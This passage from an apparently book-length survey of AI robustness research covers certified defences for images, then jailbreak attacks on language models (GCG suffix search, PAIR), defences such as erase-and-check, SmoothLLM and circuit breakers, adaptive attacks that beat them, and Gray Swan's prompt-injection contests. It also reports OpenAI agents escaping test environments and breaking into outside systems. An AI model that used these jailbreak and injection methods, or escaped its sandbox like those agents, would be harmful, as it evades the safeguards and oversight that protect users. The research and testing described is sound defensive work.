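More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise, even for a network trained on noisy images. The radii are also small. A distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one colour value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 each on the scale from 0 to 255. But no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time, and *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) still counted smoothing among the best methods four years later.

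### Why large images are harder

Many attacks limit the change to each colour value rather than the total distance. Changing all d values by the same amount t gives a total distance of t√d, so a certified distance R only covers changes of up to R/√d per value. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the radius of 0.64 in the example covers a change of 0.0017 per value, which is less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255.

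The usual limit of 8 steps per value corresponds to a distance of about 12. With pA still at 0.9, certifying that distance would require a σ of about 9.5. The original values only run from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would leave nothing to recognise.

At the University of Maryland, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* whether a different kind of noise could certify a larger radius. They measured changes with the ℓp norm, a family of distance measures in which p = 2 is straight-line distance and larger values of p give more weight to the largest single change. As p goes to infinity, only the largest change counts, which is the per-value limit. For p > 2, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), or 1/√d for the per-value limit, when the noise for every colour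 value is drawn independently from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. The bell curve already achieves this rate, so other noise of this kind can improve the radius by at most a constant factor.

The reason resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about why adversarial examples exist. The attacker's small changes add up in proportion to d, but the sum of the random noise typically grows only as √d, so on a large enough image the attacker's total exceeds that of the noise.

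The limit in this proof does not apply to straight-line distance. Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, so σ can increase with resolution. Later researchers tried to reduce the number of dimensions instead. *Projected Randomized Smoothing* removes the less informative directions in the data before adding noise, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in a lower-dimensional space.

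### Patches

A sticker on a stop sign does not fit either kind of limit, because it changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. Researchers call this a patch attack. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues at Maryland, including Tom Goldstein, first re-tested two defences that tried to find and suppress patches, using patches that covered 2 per cent of an ImageNet photograph. One defence kept 78 per cent accuracy when the attacker ignored it, but only 14 per cent under an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the defence. The other's accuracy fell from 56 to 13 per cent.

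Chiang and colleagues then produced the first certified defence against patches. They allowed every pixel under the patch to take any value from 0 to 1 and kept the other pixels fixed. They used these ranges to calculate the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could reach, and continued layer by layer to the output. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest score of every other label, no patch in that position can change the answer. They repeated this for every position, which means 784 calculations for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on an image of 32 by 32. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of that size in ten categories, their best model had a certified accuracy of 30.3 per cent and labelled only 47.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

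Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, also at Maryland, did much better by returning to voting. They showed the classifier one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, instead of adding noise. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 possible strips if they can wrap around the edge. When each strip is 4 pixels wide, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, so the attacker controls at most 8 votes. Moving 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by 16, so a winner with a vote of 25 to 7 stays ahead wherever the attacker puts the patch.

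An earlier version of this approach kept a random selection of separate pixels. Keeping neighbouring pixels together works better because the attacker's pixels are also together. In one of Levine and Feizi's examples, four separate pixels from an 8 by 8 image have a 46 per cent chance of including part of a 3 by 3 patch, compared with 25 per cent for a single block of four. There are also few enough strips to check every one, so the guarantee is exact and does not depend on random sampling.

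Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 57.6 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered images to 83.8 per cent. On ImageNet, with the larger patches from the earlier test, certified accuracy was only 13.9 per cent. The better uncertified defence kept almost the same accuracy, 14 per cent, under Chiang and colleagues' attack, but a stronger attack could lower that figure.

Other researchers soon improved on these numbers. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reported 60 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. *PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any image classifier, whereas many earlier methods needed special network designs that limited their accuracy. All these guarantees apply to patches up to a stated size. The stickers on the stop sign were in several places, so a single certified square would have to be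 large enough to contain them all.

### Erase-and-check

Certificates for images hold only if the attacker makes limited changes, and a jailbreak doesn't have to. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) still gives a guarantee against jailbreak suffixes, which an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. Aounon Kumar, who had led the Maryland work on high dimensions, was by then at Harvard, and Soheil Feizi at Maryland was again a co-author.

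Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, which can be any program that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d erased tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a harmful request. Erasing 15 tokens leaves the original request, so the procedure rejects the prompt if the filter labels that request harmful on its own. The same is true of every suffix of up to 20 tokens, including ones nobody has invented yet.

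The researchers could therefore measure certified accuracy by testing the filter on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. One filter, which used the language model Llama 2, caught 92 per cent of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a common test collection. The other used DistilBERT, a much smaller model, which they fine-tuned on 400 of those requests, and it caught all of the remaining 120. Without erase-and-check, a suffix of only 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

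The main risk is rejecting safe prompts, because the filter has many chances to make a mistake. A harmless question can also sound dangerous once its last words are erased. "How do I kill the mould in my bathroom?" becomes "How do I kill the". Kumar and colleagues therefore included shortened safe prompts when they trained DistilBERT. With up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure accepted 97 per cent of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98 per cent with DistilBERT. However, ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and the published examples are general-knowledge questions that do not resemble harmful requests.

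An attacker can also add text elsewhere in the prompt. If the added tokens form one block in an unknown position, the procedure has to try erasing every possible block of up to d tokens, which took about 0.3 seconds with DistilBERT for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the tokens can be scattered, it has to try erasing every combination of up to d tokens. A prompt of 14 tokens has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens missing, and checking a prompt against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds on average. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster procedures that check only some of the shortened versions. One caught more than 90 per cent of prompts with adversarial suffixes while checking 30 per cent of the shortened versions, but it had no guarantee.

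They also compared the method with a vote like the one in randomized smoothing. If the filter had to label most of the shortened versions harmful, the procedure could certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens. Erase-and-check needs only one harmful label because it does not have to protect against attacks that make a safe request look harmful, which few users would try on their own requests.

### Certificates since 2023

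Later certificates for language models have mostly returned to voting. SmoothLLM, a University of Pennsylvania defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, came with a certificate that assumes an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, and attack success falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from two known kinds of attack. This guarantee is more realistic, but it may not cover attacks that still work after more changes.

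Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, remove random parts of the text that an attacker could alter and leave a fixed part of the prompt intact. Their guarantee covers changes up to a certain number of tokens. They also train the model to handle the missing text. On Llama-3, a 2024 model, they report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2 per cent was measured against particular attacks and is not part of the guarantee.

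*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports a smoothing defence that works on closed models and withstands adaptive attacks. The claim about adaptive attacks needs an independent test, because Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences for language models in 2025.

### Why "harmful" has no mathematical limit

A certificate for an image assumes that a tiny change does not alter what the image shows, which few people would dispute. A photograph of a school bus still shows a school bus after such a change, so a different label must be a mistake. For text, the number of changed tokens does not reliably show whether a request is still harmful. One extra word can make a harmful request harmless, and an attacker can reword a request completely without making it any safer. Harm also has no agreed formula, as Rando and colleagues noted about jailbreak outputs.

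Erase-and-check avoids the problem by leaving the decision to the filter. The theorem guarantees that extra tokens, up to the limit, cannot hide a request the filter would otherwise catch. It does not cover requests the filter misses, such as one an attacker has reworded or spread over several messages. The 92 and 100 per cent figures therefore apply to AdvBench requests with added tokens, and certified accuracy could differ on another collection.

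The theorem also treats added text as if it could never change whether a request is harmful. Suppose a moderator pastes a threatening message into a chatbot and adds "Does this break our rules?" The procedure erases the question, checks the threat alone, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels the threat harmful. The guarantee requires this rejection because the procedure cannot distinguish the moderator's question from an attacker's suffix.

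## Automated attacks on language models: Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon invented the suffixes that erase-and-check tries to remove. Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, inventing scenarios and rewording them until one worked. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that a computer could find jailbreaks by optimisation, much as earlier attacks had found small changes to images. The team included Kolter and Fredrikson at Carnegie Mellon, and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, then at Google DeepMind.

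### Searching for a suffix

Attacks on image classifiers aim at a single label, but a model could word a harmful answer in countless ways. Zou and colleagues therefore aimed at the first few words of the answer. They looked for added text that would make the model begin by agreeing to the request and restating it, since a model that has begun like this usually carries on and answers. Their search minimises

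L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

where p is the probability that the model produces exactly that opening. If p is one in a million, L is about 13.8, and if p is one in two, L is about 0.7. The request stays as the user wrote it, and only the suffix changes. The opening has to restate the request because a single agreeable word is too easy a target. The search could then settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and do something harmless.

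This search is much harder for text than for images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but can only swap a token for another from a fixed list. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. The gradient gives only a rough estimate of what each swap would do. Earlier in 2023, Carlini and other researchers had reported that automatic searches could not reliably attack safety-trained models.

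Zou and colleagues used the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, then tested a sample of them on the model and kept the best. They called the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The main difference from AutoPrompt, an older method, is that GCG considers swaps throughout the suffix in each round instead of at a single position. On the hardest test, which required the model to output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded for 57 per cent of strings on Llama 2, compared with 3 per cent for AutoPrompt.

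A universal suffix works on many requests, including ones not used in the search, and a transferable suffix also works on other models. The team pursued both goals by optimising over many cases at once, as Eykholt and colleagues had done with stop signs. They searched for one suffix that lowered L across 25 harmful requests, and for transfer they also combined the results from two or four open-weight models.

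### Success rates in 2023

The researchers built a test set called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. (Kumar and colleagues later used a version with 520 instructions.) They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which can require human judgement. With white-box access, one universal suffix worked on 98 of 100 new instructions for Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chatbot, and 84 of 100 for Llama 2. AutoPrompt also worked on 98 for Vicuna but only 35 for Llama 2.

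The team then took suffixes they had found on Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, and tried them with 388 instructions on five commercial models to which they had only black-box access.

| Model | Instruction alone | One suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
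| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts an instruction as a success if at least one suffix worked, so it reflects an attacker who tries several suffixes. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 (87.9 per cent) and GPT-4 (53.6 per cent). PaLM 2's figures are not comparable with the others, because the team checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any one was harmful.

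Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Claude 2 almost always resisted, although the researchers got some harmful answers from it by adding a manual step. Among the commercial models, the automated search worked best on GPT-3.5. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each instruction that had failed on that model, and nearly all of the reworded instructions worked.

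Before publication, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The researchers were pessimistic about defences. Developers almost never use the best defences from image research, such as randomized smoothing, because they are costly and cover only narrow attacks. The researchers wrote that if language models followed the same pattern, the field should consider alternatives to repairing models that can already produce harmful content.

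### Circuit breakers

A year later, some of the same researchers proposed a defence. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) still altered a finished model, but they worked on its activations rather than its answers. Most of the team did the work at Gray Swan, and Kolter took part as an adviser to the company.

A safety-trained model can still write harmful text if an attack gets past its refusal, and adversarial training on known attacks often fails against new ones. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model must produce certain activations to write harmful text, whatever the prompt. A defence that disrupts those activations would not have to be designed for a particular attack.

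The method needs two collections of text. One contains harmful text that should trip the breaker, and the other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals that should stay as they are. The researchers froze the original model and fine-tuned a copy with two penalties:

L_break = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text

L_keep = ‖h_old − h_new‖₂ on ordinary text

h_old and h_new are the activations of the original model and the copy on the same text. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first penalty, L_break, therefore turns the copy's activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, and then falls to zero. The second keeps the copy's activations on ordinary text close to the original ones. At the start of training almost all the weight is on L_break, and by the end the two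 penalties count equally. If the training works, a harmful answer breaks off or becomes incoherent soon after it begins.

The breaker is harder to train in models that already refuse well, because a harmful request in the training text mostly triggers the refusal instead of the activations that the breaker has to change. The researchers therefore deleted the harmful requests from the training text and kept only the harmful answers.

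They tested the result on HarmBench requests, both unmodified and with nine kinds of attack. MT-Bench, in the last column, tests conversational ability, with a maximum score of 10.

| Model | Average attack success rate | Success rate of GCG suffixes | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 88.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B with adversarial training | 31.7% | 7.8% | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 11.2% | 7.53 |
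| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | 44.5% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 2.5% | 8.00 |

Adversarial training against GCG made a model slightly more resistant to that attack than circuit breakers did. But one of the other attacks still succeeded 68.7 per cent of the time, and the model lost much more conversational ability than the one with circuit breakers. The team also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations, and reported that attacks on it succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time on average.

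One of the nine attacks changes the numbers that represent each token inside the model. This gives the attacker much more freedom than typing text, and the team called it unrealistically strong. They reported that it succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time on Llama-3 with circuit breakers. About a month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached a 100 per cent success rate. Schwinn acknowledged that the finding might not carry over to attackers who can only send prompts.

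### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues settled that question in October 2025 by reaching a 100 per cent success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, using prompts alone. Nasr and Carlini, two of the six researchers behind the suffix attack, were among the main contributors. The team classed circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, which does not quite match the original description, in which the training text consisted of harmful answers. The result still contradicts the claim that the defence would work regardless of the attack.

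The attack on circuit breakers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better prompts, scoring each one by how well it worked. Against other defences, the researchers used a search in which a language model repeatedly varied the most successful prompts, and they also ran an online contest with more than 500 human attackers. They tried gradient-based attacks too, but considered them still unreliable on text and generally recommended the other methods. By 2025, GCG was no longer a demanding test, although developers of new defences often ran it unchanged and reported the result as evidence of robustness.

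Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Two of the twelve defences rely on instructions alone. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of prompt injections succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a version of SecAlign, a Berkeley defence, the adaptive search raised the success rate from 2 to 96 per cent. Four other defences are separate filters that check text for attacks. The search got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time.

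MELON, another of the twelve, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model still takes the same actions, the instructions probably came from something it read, so MELON raises an alarm. The search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of its design and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge.

On a selection of these tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded on all of them. Nasr and colleagues did not study the resources an attack requires. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do, and accepted that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. They also pointed to searching for new attacks during training and training against them, an approach with a better record in image research.

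### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan runs contests in which members of the public try to break AI models for prize money, a practice that security researchers call red teaming. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents with simulated tools break their own rules, for example by opening another patient's medical records. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest.

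Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. They caused more than 62,000 violations, roughly one for every 29 attempts, and succeeded against every model on every type of target behaviour. An automated judge scored the attempts, and human experts handled appeals. Success rates per user session were higher, at 5.7 per cent when attackers addressed the agent directly and 27.1 per cent when they hid instructions in material the agent would read.

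Gray Swan then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, and most came close to 100 per cent with ten. More capable models were not reliably harder to break.

The next contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), focused on prompt injection. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, under a new condition, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

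In this contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are lower than the 2025 session rates, but that does not show that agents had become safer, because the second contest counted individual attempts, required concealment and used different scenarios.

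Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how often a single-turn attack would work, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, a few of whom produced a large share of the successes, so an expert could do considerably better than the average.

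Gray Swan has continued to run the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a new three-week contest on prompt injection against finished agent products, sponsored by Reflection and other laboratories.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now trains its models against automated attackers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, describes GPT-Red, a system that searches for attacks so that the model can learn to resist them. Nasr and colleagues recommended a similar approach.

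OpenAI first tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of harmful prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker not used in training. Astra refused at high rates and did better than its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI's attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier models. A second test used attackers that adapt to the model's answers during a conversation. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a given number of attempts. Astra improved on earlier models here too. OpenAI ran both tests without the extra filters that protect the public product.

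OpenAI gives more precise figures for prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23 per cent. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about one-eighteenth of its previous level. Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attempts to override a developer's instructions.

A failure rate of 0.21 per cent can still matter when attacks are easy to repeat. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about an 88 per cent chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

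These numbers can't be used to rank Astra against the earlier models, because the attackers, scenarios and scoring differ from those in the Gray Swan contests. OpenAI also measured Astra's resistance to prompt injection with GPT-Red, the same system it used in training. Astra resists GPT-Red well, but human attackers beat automated ones in 2025 and might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. OpenAI did arrange outside tests of Astra with Gray Swan.

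### Kolter's committee at OpenAI

Kolter has chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board. According to the company's description, which Peters quoted in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major models, and the committee can, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns.

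The role became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to change its corporate structure. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that both made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company. OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that formally controls the business, and he can attend every meeting of the for-profit board as an observer.

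Accounts of the committee's power differ. O'Brien wrote that its four members could halt a release, while Kolter said they could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee has the final say over new models, including Astra. Under OpenAI's 2024 wording, the committee shares its power over releases with the rest of the board. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

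That confidentiality also hides its part in the pauses of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It introduced further safety practices later that month. In an explanation quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if a model's capabilities outran its safety work.

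By 10 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, 凤凰网 reported, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside computer systems. The committee may have ordered the pauses, approved them or only heard about them. It did not prevent the release of Astra in September.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has since added Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback while at OpenAI, to the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify, but because the committee is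 confidential, outsiders can verify little about it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy nonprofit that has criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice but that nobody yet knew whether OpenAI would act on its commitments.

Kolter's connection with Gray Swan raises a question about conflicts of interest. He chairs the committee that reviews OpenAI's models, and he co-founded Gray Swan, which helps OpenAI test them. OpenAI helped sponsor the 2025 contest and worked with Gray Swan on the tests of Astra. Kolter is also a senior author of the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, alongside researchers from OpenAI. Gray Swan benefits from good relations with OpenAI, while the committee may need to say that a test was too weak.

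The public contests have some protection against this. Participants see the models under random names, programs check the harmful action in 39 of the 41 scenarios in the 2026 paper, and Gray Swan gives the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Those measures do not cover tests that Gray Swan runs for a single developer, where much depends on Kolter's financial interest in the company and on whether he steps aside when the committee considers the results. The question has received little public discussion, and neither Kolter nor OpenAI appears to have published a reply.

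## Jailbreak tests and defences: the University of Pennsylvania

The Carnegie Mellon search needed white-box access to at least one model, and the suffixes it found looked like gibberish. In October 2023, a group at the University of Pennsylvania published a defence against such suffixes and, a week later, an attack that writes readable prompts and needs only a model's answers. The group included Hassani, Pappas, Wong and two doctoral students, Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey. Other researchers were also publishing attacks and defences, each with their own test requests and scoring rules, so it was hard to tell which worked best. In 2024 the group helped build a common test.

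### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model receives a description of the harmful content it should obtain and writes a prompt. The target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If not, the attacker model receives the answer and the verdict, assesses what to improve, and writes a new prompt. The researchers ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds, so PAIR sent the target at most 90 queries for each harmful request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG, the suffix search.

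They tried PAIR on 100 harmful requests:

| Target model | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – |

The averages leave out requests where PAIR failed, so they understate the effort a tester would need. Most successes came in the first or second round.

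PAIR was useful because most people who test a commercial model see only its outputs. They can run PAIR on the product itself, whereas with GCG they would have to rely on transfer from an open-weight model. On Vicuna, a successful PAIR attack took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, while GCG took nearly two hours on a specialised processor. PAIR's prompts are also in ordinary language, so a tester can read them and see how the attack worked.

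The attacker does not have to be the most capable model. Mixtral, an open-weight model, jailbroke Vicuna on 88 per cent of requests, while the much larger GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69 per cent. The researchers suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10 per cent of a jailbreak suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1 per cent. They built a defence on this weakness, using the majority vote from randomized smoothing, a method for certifying the robustness of image classifiers.

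SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly replaces a fixed share of the characters in each one. It alters the whole prompt because it does not know whether there is a suffix or where it might be. The model answers every copy, and a judge JB gives each answer 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not. The defence then takes a vote:

V = 1 if (1/N) · Σ JB(answer to copy j) > ½, and 0 otherwise

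Finally, it returns one of the answers that agrees with the result. If most copies led to a refusal, the user gets a refusal.

Robey and colleagues' attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10 per cent of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the damaged suffix still works on one copy in five, the chance that at least six of ten copies produce jailbreaks is 0.6 per cent. If the attacker writes a persuasive story instead, it might still work on four copies in five, because a few typing errors do not hide its meaning. The chance of at least six jailbreaks would then be 97 per cent. The majority vote makes the more common result more certain, so it helps the defender only if the alterations usually break the attack.

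With more than six copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98 per cent on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2 to below 1 per cent on both. It was much less effective against readable attacks. When Chao and colleagues passed their PAIR prompts through SmoothLLM, the success rate fell from 88 to 39 per cent on Vicuna and from 48 to 25 per cent on GPT-4. Another defence, which rejects text that looks unlike normal language, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56 to 3 per cent but PAIR's only from 88 to 81 per cent.

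SmoothLLM multiplies the computation needed for every answer by the number of copies of the prompt, although just two copies reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98 to about 14 per cent. Altering the text also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 5 per cent of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent.

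Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG cannot follow a gradient through random character changes, so they built a smoother imitation of the defence, optimised suffixes against it, and used them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. But they tested only suffixes, and the defence is weak against readable text. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), a follow-up by a team that included several of the Penn researchers, replaced the character changes with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning.

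### JailbreakBench

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) set out to make jailbreak results comparable. The Penn group worked with researchers from ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and Sony AI. They complained that the field had no standard way to evaluate jailbreaks, that papers counted costs differently, and that many researchers kept their prompts secret, so nobody could repeat their experiments.

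The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The team wrote 55 of them and took the rest from earlier collections. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, the counterpart to a request for a fake charity plan asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A defence that reacts to alarming words would refuse both. Even without a defence, Llama 2 refused more than 60 per cent of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9 per cent. The leaderboard has a lenient limit, flagging a defence only if it refuses more than 90 per cent of the harmless requests.

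Under the threat model, an attacker may use a text prompt of any length but may not change the developer's instructions to the model or write the start of its answer. Researchers state whether their attack had white-box access, had black-box access or transferred from another model. The team chose not to standardise the attacks, because an adaptive attack has to suit the defence.

For each submission, the benchmark stores the prompts, the model's answers, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries. Other researchers can use these records, which Chao and colleagues call artefacts, to check a result or test a new defence without repeating the attack. Publishing working jailbreaks also helps attackers, but the team argued that most attack code was already public and that developers could train models on the prompts. They shared the artefacts with leading AI companies before publishing them.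 GCG's success rate on the GPT models later dropped to about 5 per cent, probably because OpenAI had patched the models.

The first results varied widely by attack. Against Llama 2, PAIR never succeeded, GCG succeeded 3 per cent of the time, and a method that combined a hand-written prompt with random search succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Prompts found by that method on undefended models also got past SmoothLLM 68 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 56 per cent on GPT-4. The SmoothLLM paper had reported near-zero rates for the same kind of attack on a different set of requests. Nobody had adapted these prompts to SmoothLLM, so an adapted attack could succeed more often.

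### How the judge changes a score

Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 answers, using the majority opinion of three experts as the correct verdict. The experts agreed with each other about 95 per cent of the time. The table shows four of the judges. Its last column, calculated from their error rates, shows how many of 100 answers each would label as jailbreaks if exactly 50 were real jailbreaks.

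| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers marked as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed | Reported success if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 78% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 57% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 24% |
| Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 53% |

The same answers could give an attack success rate of 24 or 78 per cent, depending on the judge. The team chose Llama-3-70B as its judge. It was about as accurate as GPT-4, and its parameters are public, so it cannot change without notice. Researchers who submit an attack may not use this judge to develop it, because they could end up finding prompts that exploit the judge's errors instead of jailbreaking the model.

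The Penn group reported GCG's success rate on Vicuna as 98 per cent in the SmoothLLM paper, 56 per cent in the PAIR paper and 80 per cent in JailbreakBench. The last two used the same 100 requests but different judges. PAIR beat GCG by 88 per cent to 56 when Llama Guard was the judge, but GCG beat PAIR by 80 per cent to 69 when Llama-3-70B was. These were separate runs, so the change of judge may not explain the whole reversal.

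### Jailbreaking robots

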